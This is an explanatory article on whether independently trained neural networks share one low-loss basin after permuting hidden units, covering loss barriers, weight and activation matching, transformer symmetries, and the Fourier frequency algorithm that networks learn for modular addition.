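# Whether neural network solutions share a single basin: the evidence from modular addition

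## Loss barriers, permutation symmetry and the meanings of "single basin"

A neural network turns an input into an output using a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step until the loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are, is small. Training the same network twice on the same task from different random starts produces different weights, even if the two networks perform about equally well. The single basin hypothesis is that most solutions found by training still lie in the same low-loss region of the space of all possible weights, after one network's hidden units are reordered for comparison with another. Reordering is allowed because the order of hidden units is arbitrary.

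Networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, may be a counterexample to this hypothesis. Each training run settles on its own few wave frequencies, and reordering the units cannot turn one frequency into another. Whether that refutes the hypothesis depends on what "the same region" means, and researchers have used the phrase for claims of quite different strength.

### The loss barrier

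A network with a million weights is a single point in a space of a million dimensions. The loss landscape is the loss as a function of that point, with high loss as high ground, and a solution is a point of low loss that training has reached. The simplest test of whether two solutions A and B share a region is to walk straight from one to the other. At a fraction λ of the way, every weight equals (1 − λ) times its value in A plus λ times its value in B, so that λ = ½ gives the plain average of the two networks. The loss barrier is the highest loss on this walk, minus the mean of the losses at its ends:

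barrier(A, B) = max over 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1 of L((1 − λ)A + λB) − ½(L(A) + L(B))

If two solutions have losses of 0.10 and 0.12 and the loss peaks at 1.51 on the line between them, the barrier is 1.51 minus the mean of the two losses, or 1.40. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) uses this formula for solutions of roughly equal loss. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (Sharma, Kwok and colleagues, 2024) instead subtracts an average of the two losses weighted by position on the line. The two formulas give the same barrier when the end losses are equal.

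Two solutions are mode connected if some continuous path between them, usually a curved one, stays at low loss. They are linearly mode connected if the straight line between them stays at low loss. In practice no barrier is exactly zero, so researchers need a cut-off. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) sampled 30 evenly spaced points on each line and counted the solutions as connected if error increased by less than 2%, to allow for noise.

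By that standard, the straight line usually fails. Frankle and colleagues made two copies of a randomly initialised image classifier and trained them on the same pictures in different orders. Error along the line between the trained copies rose to the level of random guessing for every classifier they tested except a small network for handwritten digits, where it rose by less than a percentage point. Sharma and colleagues measured an error barrier of around 70% between two image classifiers that started from different random weights. Frankle and colleagues still expected all their networks to be mode connected, meaning joined by curved low-loss paths, because earlier work had found such paths between networks of the same kind.

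Both of these measurements concern error, the share of wrong answers, and an error or accuracy barrier differs from a loss barrier. Accuracy records only whether the right answer got the highest score. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, also penalises a right answer given with little confidence. The two measures can differ greatly on modular addition. In one run in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026), training accuracy reached 100% at around epoch 1,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and training loss then fell from about 0.002 to about 0.0002. A line between two solutions with a loss of 0.0002 could therefore pass through a point with ten times that loss and no wrong answers on the training data. Loss can also give the more favourable result. Ainsworth and colleagues merged two networks trained on separate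 datasets into one that beat both on test loss but did not beat both on accuracy. Some authors define linear mode connectivity by error, as *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) does, so a report of "no barrier" is hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to loss or error.

### Permutation symmetry

Two networks can have a high barrier between them even if they have learned the same thing. For example, suppose a network has one input x and two hidden units. Each hidden unit multiplies x by a weight and replaces any negative result with zero, and the output is a weighted sum of the two units. We can swap the units, moving each one's incoming and outgoing weights with it.

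| Network | Hidden weights | Output weights | Output at x = 1 | Output at x = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, −1 | 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Units swapped | −1, 1 | 3, 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Halfway between them | 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

The original and the swapped network compute the same function, but their average outputs 0 for every x. If the correct outputs are 2 and 3, the mean squared error is 0 at both ends of the line and (4 + 9)/2 = 6.5 in the middle, so a barrier of 6.5 separates two networks that differ only in the order of their units. Swapping the units back removes the barrier.

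The same holds for a layer of any width. If we reorder the rows of the weight matrix that leads into the layer, reorder the layer's biases in the same way, and reorder the columns of the next matrix to match, the network's function does not change, because the activation function acts on each unit separately. This is permutation symmetry. A layer of d units has d! orderings, and multiplying these factorials over all hidden layers gives the number of equivalent copies of a network (Crisostomi, 2026, *Model Merging*). For a plain network with three layers of 512 units, Ainsworth and colleagues put the count at 10^3498 (cubing 512! gives a larger number, about 4 × 10^3499). For ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, their figure is 10^55109. For comparison, they give an upper estimate of 10^82 atoms in the observable universe.

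Every solution has an enormous number of copies, and only the random seed determines which one a training run reaches. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, stress that a discrete symmetry such as this one copies minima without connecting them. Minima related by a continuous symmetry are connected. In a network like the one above, for example, doubling a unit's incoming weight and halving its outgoing weight leaves the function unchanged, as does every intermediate rescaling. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, have a further continuous symmetry in their attention layers, where a matching change to the key weights can cancel any invertible change to the query weights. The single basin hypothesis allows only for permutations, so two networks that differ by one of these continuous symmetries can count as far apart even though they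 compute the same function.

### Three claims under one name

A basin, strictly, is a low-loss region within which straight lines between solutions stay at low loss. Tian and colleagues work with something looser, a "low-loss region", which is simply the set of all weights whose loss is at or below a threshold, whatever its shape. Between the loose notion and the strict one, "single basin" can stand for any of these claims:

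- (a) All solutions lie in one path-connected region: some low-loss path, however crooked, leads from any solution to any other.
- (b) For any two solutions A and B there is a permutation of B, chosen with A in view, after which the straight line between them has a barrier near zero.
- (c) Each solution has one permutation of its own, and once every solution has undergone its permutation, all of them lie together in a single, nearly convex region.

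The usual wording of the hypothesis suggests (c). In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured that permutations can remove the barriers between most trained solutions. Crisostomi reads this as claiming that most solutions share "a common convex basin". Sharma and colleagues noticed that the informal statement also fits (b), which they call weak linear connectivity. They use the term strong linear connectivity for the part of (c) that concerns straight lines between the permuted solutions, and they argue that earlier published experiments support only the weak form.

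Claim (c) implies (b). If permuting A by P and B by Q gives two networks joined by a straight line of low loss, we can apply the inverse of P to every point on that line without changing its loss. The line then joins the original A to B permuted by Q and then by the inverse of P. These two steps amount to a single permutation of B, so (b) holds.

The converse fails because (b) concerns only two networks at a time. One permutation may align B with A, and another may align C with A, yet a barrier can remain between the aligned B and C. This could happen in a curved valley with A at the bend and the other two on either arm. The straight lines from A stay on the valley floor, but the line from B to C crosses the hillside. Sharma and colleagues point out that describing solutions as "lying in the same mode" implicitly assumes this cannot happen. Even low loss along the straight lines between all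 the permuted solutions would not guarantee a convex region, since three networks can form a triangle with low loss along its edges and high loss in the middle.

The relation between (a) and the others matters most for modular addition, and (a) neither implies the others nor follows from them. For example, (a) can be true while (b) is false. A ring-shaped region of low loss satisfies (a), but a straight line between points on opposite sides of the ring crosses the higher loss in the centre, and there may be no permutation that brings the two points to the same side.

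It is less obvious that (b) can be true while (a) is false. Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units, two outputs and no activation function, trained to reproduce its input. Its weights form two 2 × 2 matrices whose product must be the identity matrix. One solution sets both matrices to the identity. Swapping the hidden units gives another, in which the first matrix has determinant −1 instead of 1. The pair satisfies (b) because the two solutions are permuted copies of each other. But any continuous path between them must take the determinant of the first matrix through zero, where the network loses one direction of its input and cannot reproduce it. No path, straight or curved, therefore stays at low loss. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves the general version for linear networks with invertible weights, where permutations connect minima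 that are otherwise disconnected. Extra units may remove such gaps. Zhao and colleagues report a proof that adding one unit per layer to a tanh network of the smallest sufficient size merges all the permuted copies into one connected set.

One version of the conjecture does imply (a). Sharma and colleagues observe that the formal statement by Entezari and colleagues is stronger than the informal one usually cited. Under the formal statement, each network A has a single permuted copy A′ that is linearly connected to every solution B in the set, without permuting B. Since A is also in the set, the straight segments from A to A′ and from A′ to B form a low-loss path between the unpermuted networks A and B. Sharma and colleagues knew of no direct evidence for this version.

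A counterexample to (b) therefore also refutes (c), but not necessarily (a). Finding one is hard. The hypothesis concerns only solutions that training finds, so Ainsworth and colleagues acknowledge that they don't refute it by constructing a pair of networks by hand for which no permutation works. Also, (b) requires only that some permutation works, and there are 10^3498 candidates, too many to try. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the permutation that brings two sets of weights closest together is NP-hard (no known method solves every case in reasonable time) for networks with more than two layers. A search may fail even if a suitable permutation exists, so Sharma and colleagues don't count such failures as evidence either way. A critic of (b) needs a reason, based on what the networks compute, why no permutation could work.

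### Modular addition and grokking

Modular addition is a small enough task that such reasons can be found. The network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must output (a + b) mod p, the remainder when their sum is divided by p. With p = 97, the inputs 50 and 60 give 110 − 97 = 13. There are only 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible questions, none of them ambiguous or mislabelled. The standard experiment, introduced by OpenAI researchers, trains a small transformer on a random half of them and keeps the other half for validation. The network soon answers all the training questions correctly but fails on the rest, and its validation accuracy climbs only much later. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. It depends on which questions the network is trained on. When Tian and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten random seeds and a split that always kept a + b and b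 + a in the same half, validation accuracy stayed low.

A network that has memorised the training half of the table has a low training loss but still cannot add, so whether it counts as a "solution" depends on which data define the loss. If the same loss limit applies to each question, the low-loss region for the full table lies inside the region for the training half. Networks that have grokked are in the smaller region. Claim (a), which Tian and colleagues state as a conjecture, is about this smaller region. They propose that, with p = 97, all weights with a loss of at most 0.0015 on the full table form a single path-connected region. They base this on low-loss paths that they found between independently trained networks, and they distinguish this kind of connectivity from linear connectivity.

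## The case for a single basin after permutation

The evidence for a single basin comes from measuring the loss along straight lines between trained networks, most of them image classifiers. The conjecture and an indirect test of it appeared in 2021, fast methods for finding permutations in 2022, and results on transformers in 2025.

### The conjecture and the shuffled copies

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way to train a network, computes each step on a random batch of the data. Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most solutions found by SGD belong to a set S in which, after suitable permutations, no barrier remains on the straight line between any two members. Their formal version applies only above some unspecified width (the number of units in a layer) and allows a small share of SGD solutions to fall outside S. The conjecture therefore doesn't cover narrow networks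 or low-loss weights that SGD would rarely reach.

They set aside the rescaling of units because SGD tends to balance the weights, so independent runs should end up with similar scalings. But every ordering of the units is equally likely.

They acknowledged that their theoretical support was slight. They proved a version of the conjecture for untrained, randomly initialised networks with one hidden layer. After a suitable permutation, the output of the network with averaged weights differs from the average of the two networks' outputs by at most an amount that shrinks roughly as h^(−1/(2d + 4)), where h is the width and d is the number of inputs. For a 28 × 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit, d = 784, so halving this bound would take 2^1572 times as many hidden units.

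Testing the conjecture directly was impractical in 2021. Entezari and colleagues put the limit of exhaustive search at one layer of 24 units (though the count they give, 2 × 10^13 orderings, is for 16 units). They therefore made many copies of one trained network and randomly shuffled the units in each. These copies satisfy the conjecture by construction, since undoing the shuffle removes every barrier. If independently trained networks have the same barriers between them as the shuffled copies, a new random seed may do little more than shuffle the units.

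The barriers in the two sets matched across more than 3,000 trained networks, changing in nearly the same way with width, depth and dataset. They also responded similarly to simulated annealing, a search that tries random changes to the permutation. For networks with one hidden layer trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the search removed the barrier at every width.

The match is much weaker evidence for deep networks. The barrier between unpermuted copies of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, was 0.897 on CIFAR-10 and 0.990 on CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. Random guessing gives about the same error rates, and barriers that have reached this limit look alike whatever their cause. The search also failed on the shuffled copies of deep networks, even though a perfect permutation certainly existed for them.

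Ainsworth and colleagues raised a more basic objection. Shuffled copies of one network have high barriers between them, so comparing barriers before searching for permutations could give the same result even if SGD found several distinct families of solutions, with high barriers within and between them. Showing that there is only one family requires finding the permutations that remove the barriers.

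### Three ways to find a permutation

Ainsworth and colleagues proposed three methods for this in 2022. All of them leave network A alone and reorder the units of network B.

Activation matching pairs units that respond to the same inputs. It runs the training examples through both networks and records a layer's activations in two tables, X for A and Y for B, with one row per unit and one column per example. It then finds the permutation P that minimises ‖X − PY‖², the sum of squared differences between paired rows. This is a linear assignment problem, like matching d workers to d jobs when each worker has a fixed score for each job. Standard algorithms solve it exactly and quickly, and each layer can be matched separately.

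Weight matching uses no data. It looks for the permutations that bring the weights of B as close as possible to those of A. Let A₁, A₂ and A₃ be the weight matrices of a network with two hidden layers, and B₁, B₂ and B₃ those of the other network. Since reordering B does not change the overall size of its weights, minimising the distance is the same as maximising

⟨A₁, P₁B₁⟩ + ⟨A₂, P₂B₂P₁ᵀ⟩ + ⟨A₃, B₃P₂ᵀ⟩

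where ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. Deeper networks add more terms like the middle one.

The middle term makes the problem hard because two unknown permutations act on the same matrix, so the score for pairing two units in the first layer depends on the pairings in the second. Ainsworth and colleagues prove the hardness by starting from the quadratic assignment problem, which is known to be NP-hard. An example is placing factories on sites when the cost depends on both the traffic between factories and the distance between sites. Ainsworth and colleagues take the two matrices that make up an instance of this problem, add a large multiple of the identity matrix to one, and subtract it from the other. The two permutations in the best pair for the altered matrices must then be identical, and that permutation solves the original instance. A fast exact method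 for weight matching would therefore also solve quadratic assignment. With only one hidden layer there is no middle term, and weight matching becomes a linear assignment problem with a fast exact solution.

For deeper networks, the algorithm is approximate. Finding the best permutation for one layer while the others are held fixed is a linear assignment problem. The algorithm solves this problem for each layer in turn, in random order, and repeats until nothing changes. It always terminates, because every change increases the total score and there are finitely many permutations, but it may not find the best solution. It took 3 seconds for a plain network with three hidden layers of 512 units, and 194 seconds for a ResNet-20 at 32 times its standard width. In a few trials on a network and a shuffled copy of it, the algorithm recovered the exact shuffle within three or four passes.

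The third method, the straight-through estimator, searches for a permutation that lowers the loss of the midpoint network ½(A + PB). Permutations change in jumps, so gradients can't adjust them directly. The method therefore keeps a separate set of adjustable weights. At each step it finds the permuted copy of B nearest to those weights, averages that copy with A and measures the loss. It then updates the adjustable weights as if the jump to the nearest copy had not happened. This method gave the lowest barriers of the three but took much more computation.

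Activation matching and weight matching choose a permutation without using the loss between the two networks, so a low barrier after either one confirms a prediction. The straight-through estimator selects for low loss at the midpoint from an enormous number of candidate permutations, so a low barrier is partly a result of the selection.

### Results on image classifiers

On MNIST, all three methods removed the barrier between plain networks with three hidden layers of 512 units, although activation matching did slightly worse than the others. After weight matching, the networks between A and B had a lower test loss than either A or B.

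On CIFAR-10, Ainsworth and colleagues trained two types of image classifier, VGG-16 and ResNet-20, at several multiples of their standard widths. At the standard width, a barrier remained after weight matching, but it shrank as the networks grew wider and reached zero for the widest ResNets. As far as Ainsworth and colleagues knew, this was the first zero-barrier line between two independently trained ResNets. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, put the width needed at 16 to 32 times the standard. They note that these networks used layer normalisation, which rescales the activations of each example, instead of the usual batch normalisation. They credit Jordan and colleagues (2022) with extending the result to networks with batch normalisation and networks with no normalisation.

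For CIFAR-100, Ainsworth and colleagues trained one ResNet-20 on a subset in which 80% of the images came from half of the classes, and another on a subset with the proportions reversed. The merged network beat both on test loss but not on accuracy, and it did worse than a network trained on all the data. The experiment shows that weight matching can combine networks with different training data, but it does not demonstrate a zero barrier between ordinary CIFAR-100 classifiers.

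A barrier also remained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. Weight matching reduced it by 67% for ResNet-50, and the merged network classified 51.01% of test images correctly. Repeated passes over the layers were essential, since a single pass gave only about 7%. Ainsworth and colleagues suspected that a wider network would do better but did not test this.

For plain networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, matching failed to remove barriers near the start of training but worked better as training went on. Ainsworth and colleagues concluded that linear mode connectivity emerges from training and does not hold throughout weight space. However, matching may have failed early on partly because the search missed permutations that work. Ainsworth and colleagues cite simultaneous work by Benzing and colleagues (2022), who took a permutation found at the end of training and used it to connect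 the same networks at initialisation.

Matching also failed for VGG networks on MNIST. It failed for plain MNIST networks too when the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, was too low under SGD or too high under Adam, another common training method. "Most SGD solutions" is therefore a less uniform class than it sounds, because the same architecture and data can give connected or apparently unconnected solutions depending on a training setting.

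Ainsworth and colleagues suggested that, for narrow networks, either their methods missed a suitable permutation or some symmetry other than permutation was involved. They considered the conjecture essentially impossible to disprove for networks of realistic width, though one can check every permutation of a very small network.

### A counterexample built by hand

Ainsworth and colleagues built such a case themselves. The inputs are points (x₁, x₂) in the square from −1 to 1, and the correct label is positive if x₁ < 0 and x₂ > 0, which holds in a quarter of the square. The networks have two hidden layers of two units each. Each hidden unit replaces negative results with zero, and the network labels a point positive if its output is at least 0.

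In network A, the first hidden layer computes 1 − x₁ and max(0, −x₂). The second value is zero exactly when x₂ is not negative, so this layer has already tested x₂, while x₁ passes through untested. The second hidden layer subtracts the first value from 1, which gives max(0, x₁), and copies the other value. The output is

−max(0, x₁) − max(0, −x₂)

which is zero if both tests succeed and negative otherwise.

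Network B differs from A only in doing the tests in the opposite order. Its first hidden layer computes max(0, x₁) and x₂ + 1, and its second computes max(0, x₁) and max(0, −x₂). B gives the same output as A at every point in the square.

Each hidden layer has two possible orderings, so there are only four permutations of B to check. Averaging the weights of A with each permuted copy of B gives the following midpoint networks:

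| Layers of B with units swapped | Output at the midpoint | Points labelled positive |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −1 | None |
| Second only | −1 | None |
| First only | −max(0, x₁ − x₂) | x₂ ≥ x₁ |
| Both | −max(0, x₁ − x₂) | x₂ ≥ x₁ |

All four midpoint networks mislabel a quarter of the square. Those that output −1 everywhere mislabel the whole positive region. The others label half the square positive, which is twice the correct area. Swapping the units in both layers aligns the networks most closely, because every weight and bias outside the first weight matrix then matches. But a unit that takes x₁ as input in one network is still paired with a unit that takes x₂ in the other, so the averaged unit depends on a mixture of the two inputs.

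Ainsworth and colleagues do not count the pair against the conjecture, because they chose these weights by hand and nothing suggests that SGD would reach both A and B. (With two units per layer, the networks may also be too narrow for the formal conjecture to apply.) They call the restriction to SGD solutions "load-bearing". They also expect the same trick to work inside larger networks, such as a ResNet where some layers do nothing. If so, width alone does not rule out separate basins, and SGD must favour solutions that permutations can connect. Ainsworth and colleagues do not explain how it does this.

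This defence is reasonable, but it narrows the hypothesis. Proponents of the hypothesis accept that two networks can compute the same function in different ways and lie in different basins under every permutation. They claim only that ordinary training rarely or never produces such pairs. A task on which it regularly did would be a counterexample, and they have not ruled out that such a task exists.

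### Why weight matching works

Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, found that weight matching succeeds even though the two networks remain far apart. Matching shortened the distance between them by about 20% for plain networks on MNIST, and by only 7% for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. They also estimated the barrier from the slope and curvature of the loss at both ends of the line between the networks, a method that should be accurate when the networks are close. For ResNet-20 the estimate was 7.5, while the actual barrier at the midpoint was 0.17.

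Their explanation uses the singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into pairs of directions. The matrix maps an input along the first direction of a pair to an output along the second, scaled by a factor called the singular value. In the hidden layers, independently trained networks had almost the same singular values but different directions. Weight matching mainly aligned the directions with the largest singular values. The activations entering a hidden layer lie mostly along these directions, so aligning them keeps the layer's output similar even if most of the weights still differ.

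The alignment was far from complete. Even for the leading directions, VGG-11 and ResNet-20 reached only about 0.2, where 1 is perfect alignment. Still, this account explains why stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and higher learning rates make linear mode connectivity easier to achieve. Ito and colleagues found that both reduce the proportion of large singular values, which leaves fewer directions to align.

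Activation matching gave almost the same results as weight matching, but the straight-through estimator did not. It reduced the barrier between two ResNet-20 networks to 0.12 without making them similar, as their alignment score was only 0.013 and the distance between them did not fall. When Ito and colleagues matched two networks, B and C, separately to a third, A, the barrier between the permuted B and C was smaller after weight matching than after the straight-through estimator. Weight matching therefore gives some support to the stronger form of the hypothesis, in which all the permuted solutions share one region, while success with the straight-through estimator supports only the weaker form, which concerns two networks at a time.

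If Ito and colleagues are right, weight matching depends on both networks having learned similar leading directions, which a permutation can't create. In the first layer, reordering the hidden units changes only the output direction in each pair of input and output directions, so the network still responds to the same input directions.

### Transformers need more than permutations

Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, extended the case to transformers by allowing more kinds of symmetry. They distinguish four classes, each containing the one before:

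- Permutations reorder units. They are the only option where a curved activation function such as tanh acts on each unit separately.
- Semi-permutations can also split a unit into parts that add up to the original. This works for activation functions made of straight pieces, and for attention heads, whose outputs the network adds together.
- Orthogonal transformations rotate or reflect the whole list of activations. They apply where the network only normalises the overall length of that list, which rotation leaves unchanged.
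- Invertible transformations allow any reversible linear change between two consecutive linear steps, as with the query and key weights in attention.

The orthogonal class made the most difference. A transformer has a residual stream, a running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. No activation function acts on its entries one by one, so the stream can be rotated if the matrices that read from it and write to it are adjusted to match.

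Theus and colleagues trained small six-layer Vision Transformers to classify images, using four random seeds, and two small GPT-2-style language models on BookCorpus. Their "learned matching" starts from weight matching and then adjusts the permutations and the rotation to lower the loss of networks near the midpoint. The table gives the loss barriers on test data.

| Method | Vision Transformer, CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 type, BookCorpus |
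|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, residual stream permuted only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The barrier vanished for the Vision Transformers. It fell by about 90% for the language models, but that result comes from a single pair of networks much smaller than current language models. On CIFAR-10, learned matching removed the barrier within one or two epochs when it started from weight matching, but a barrier remained after 15 epochs when it did not.

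These results support a broader hypothesis than the original one, namely that solutions share one basin once all the symmetries of the architecture are accounted for. This version is easier to defend, because a barrier remained in every case when only permutations were allowed in the residual stream. That doesn't prove that no permutation would work, but it gives little reason to think that permutations are enough for transformers. The standard modular addition experiment uses a small transformer, so a barrier that remains there after permutation could still disappear under a rotation. Like the straight-through estimator, learned matching fits its transformation to one pair of networks at a time, so it is evidence for the weaker, pairwise form of the hypothesis.

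### What lies along an aligned line

Kiss and colleagues looked at the best points on the line between two networks, whereas a barrier measures only the worst. They trained 100 ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 at each of several widths and used weight matching to align them in 50 pairs. At 16 times the standard width, moving a tenth of the way from one network towards its aligned partner raised test accuracy by an average of 0.18 percentage points. Accuracy then fell towards the midpoint. They named this small rise near each end a "brief unexpected mid-interpolation peak", or BUMP.

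The gain depends on the direction of the step. The same step towards an unaligned partner lowered accuracy by 0.07 points, and a step towards a random point changed it by only 0.002. Alignment therefore removes the obstacle between the two networks and also means that a small step from either one towards the other slightly improves it, which makes sense if they have learned similar things. The gain does not seem to come from copying the partner's answers, though. Of the roughly 60 test images that the step corrected, the partner had classified about 41 correctly, and an unrelated third network about 39.

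The effect was larger when Kiss and colleagues set 95% of the weights to zero. This lowered average accuracy from about 94.5% to 74.6% and raised the gain from a small step to about 1.5 points. But at the standard width and at twice that width, the gain was negligible, and large barriers remained even after permutation. At least with weight matching as the search method, the evidence from CIFAR-10 still depends on networks much wider than the standard design.

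## The case against: a separate solution to modular addition for each frequency

On modular addition, ordinary training seems to regularly produce networks that solve the same task in different ways, which would count against the single basin hypothesis. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how one small transformer adds numbers modulo 113. The transformer turns addition into rotation at five of 56 possible frequencies, and a network trained from another random seed typically uses different ones.

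### Addition as rotation

On a clock face with p equally spaced positions, a hand that starts at 0 and moves a positions, then b more, ends at (a + b) mod p, because full turns make no difference. The network uses several clocks at once. On the clock with frequency k, adding one turns the hand by the angle w = 2πk/p, so the number a is at angle wa, where the hand's horizontal and vertical coordinates are cos(wa) and sin(wa).

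The algorithm has four steps:

- The embedding, a table of weights with one column for each number, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The network never has to calculate a cosine, because it can store the p values of each wave.
- The attention layer and the MLP layer (a plain layer of hidden units) multiply these values and combine the products to find where the hand ends up: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
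- The output weights give each possible answer c a score, or logit, of cos(w(a + b − c)). This equals cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). Since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each c, the network can store them as weights.
- The network adds up the scores from all its frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

The score in the third step is the cosine of the angle between the hand and the position of c. It reaches its maximum of 1 only if c is the right answer.

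For example, take p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, so the right answer is 9 − 7 = 2. At frequency 1, the angle w is 360°/7, or about 51.4°. The embedding gives cos(5w) = −0.223, sin(5w) = −0.975, cos(4w) = −0.901 and sin(4w) = −0.434. The cosine of the sum is then 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223, and the sine is 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975. These are the coordinates of a hand at 102.9°, the position of the number 2. The table shows the resulting scores for frequency 1 and for the same calculation at frequency 2.

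| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both added | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Either frequency is enough to find the right answer, but the wrong answers that score highest depend on the frequency. A network that uses only frequency 1 and a network that uses only frequency 2 therefore both get every sum right but produce different scores.

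### The evidence from one network

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied represents each number as a list of 128 values. It has one attention layer with four heads, one MLP layer with 512 hidden units, and no layer normalisation. They trained it for 40,000 epochs on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions, using AdamW with a weight decay of 1. Every step used all the training questions. They trained networks from five random seeds, and each one grokked, reaching nearly 100% accuracy on unseen questions after around 10,000 epochs.

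The embedding gave the first sign of the algorithm. Each of its 128 rows assigns one weight to each of the 113 numbers, and any such list of 113 weights can be written as a constant plus a sum of waves at 56 frequencies. In a random embedding, the waves at all 56 frequencies would be roughly the same size. In the trained network, only six frequencies had waves of non-negligible size, and the later layers made significant use of only five, called the network's key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

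The hidden units of the MLP layer fell into five clusters, one for each key frequency. For 433 of the 512 units, a formula using waves of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in the unit's activity. The clusters' output weights were also separated by frequency. For example, the output weights of the 44 units in the cluster for frequency 14 consisted almost entirely of waves of that frequency. The network is therefore close to being five smaller networks side by side, each using one frequency to do the addition.

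If the network works this way, its logits should be a weighted sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)). Nanda and colleagues fitted just five coefficients to all 113³ (about 1.4 million) logits, and the fit explained 95% of the variance. The other 5% seems to be noise, since replacing the logits with the fitted formula lowered the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

To test whether the network uses the pattern in its weights to produce its answers, the researchers also removed parts of the calculation. Deleting any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss significantly, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. The MLP layer affects the logits almost entirely through ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five key frequencies. Blocking those ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal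 probability.

This detailed analysis covers a single network, but Nanda and colleagues report broadly consistent results with other numbers of layers, fractions of training data and prime moduli.

### Why there are 56 frequencies and why a network uses several

With p = 113, the frequency k can be any whole number from 1 to 112. But k and 113 − k describe the same clock running in opposite directions, because their cosine waves are identical and their sine waves differ only in sign. That leaves 112/2 = 56 distinct frequencies.

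Any single frequency would be enough for perfect accuracy, but only by a small margin. Because 113 is prime, the numbers occupy all 113 positions on every clock, so two wrong answers are always next to the correct one. On the clock with frequency 14, these are the answers 8 above and 8 below the correct one, since 14 × 8 = 112, one position short of a full turn. They each score cos(2π/113) = 0.9985, while the correct answer scores 1. This margin of 0.0015 is the same for all 56 frequencies.

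Adding a second frequency helps because each frequency puts different answers next to each other. At frequency 35, an answer that is off by 8 scores −0.990. If all five key frequencies have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answers, which are off by 16, score about 2.59. The margin grows from 0.0015 with one frequency to 2.41 with five.

The margin matters because the loss depends on the network's confidence, which depends on differences between logits. For the right answer to be about 22,000 times as likely as the next most likely answer, their logits must differ by 10. A network with a single frequency would have to multiply its wave by about 6,500 to produce that difference, while one with the five key frequencies would have to multiply each wave by only about 4. Large multipliers need large weights, which weight decay penalises.

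Nanda and Lieberum (2022), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the blog post that preceded the paper, noted that the choice and number of frequencies appeared arbitrary and varied between random seeds. There are 3,819,816 ways to choose five frequencies out of 56. If every run picked five at random, two runs would share no frequencies about 61% of the time and would almost never share all five.

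### How a training run settles on its frequencies

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an account of this choice. It studies a simpler network with one hidden layer of 512 units and no attention, using p = 23, which allows 11 frequencies. Each hidden unit has one input weight for every number and one output weight for every answer. These weights start out random, so both sets contain waves of all 11 frequencies, each with its own magnitude and phase (how far the wave is shifted). By the end of training, each unit has kept a single frequency, and the phase of its output wave is twice the phase of its input wave.

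The doubling follows from how a unit adds. He and colleagues simplify the theory by assuming that each unit squares its input. A unit whose input weights form the wave cos(wa + φ) receives cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ). Squaring this sum produces, among other terms,

2cos(wa + φ)cos(wb + φ) = cos(w(a + b) + 2φ) + cos(w(a − b))

The first term on the right contains a + b, as required, but with a shift of 2φ. If the output weights form the wave cos(wc + ψ), they cancel the shift only when ψ = 2φ. Otherwise, the unit's score is highest at the wrong position on the clock. He and colleagues call the difference between 2φ and ψ the misalignment.

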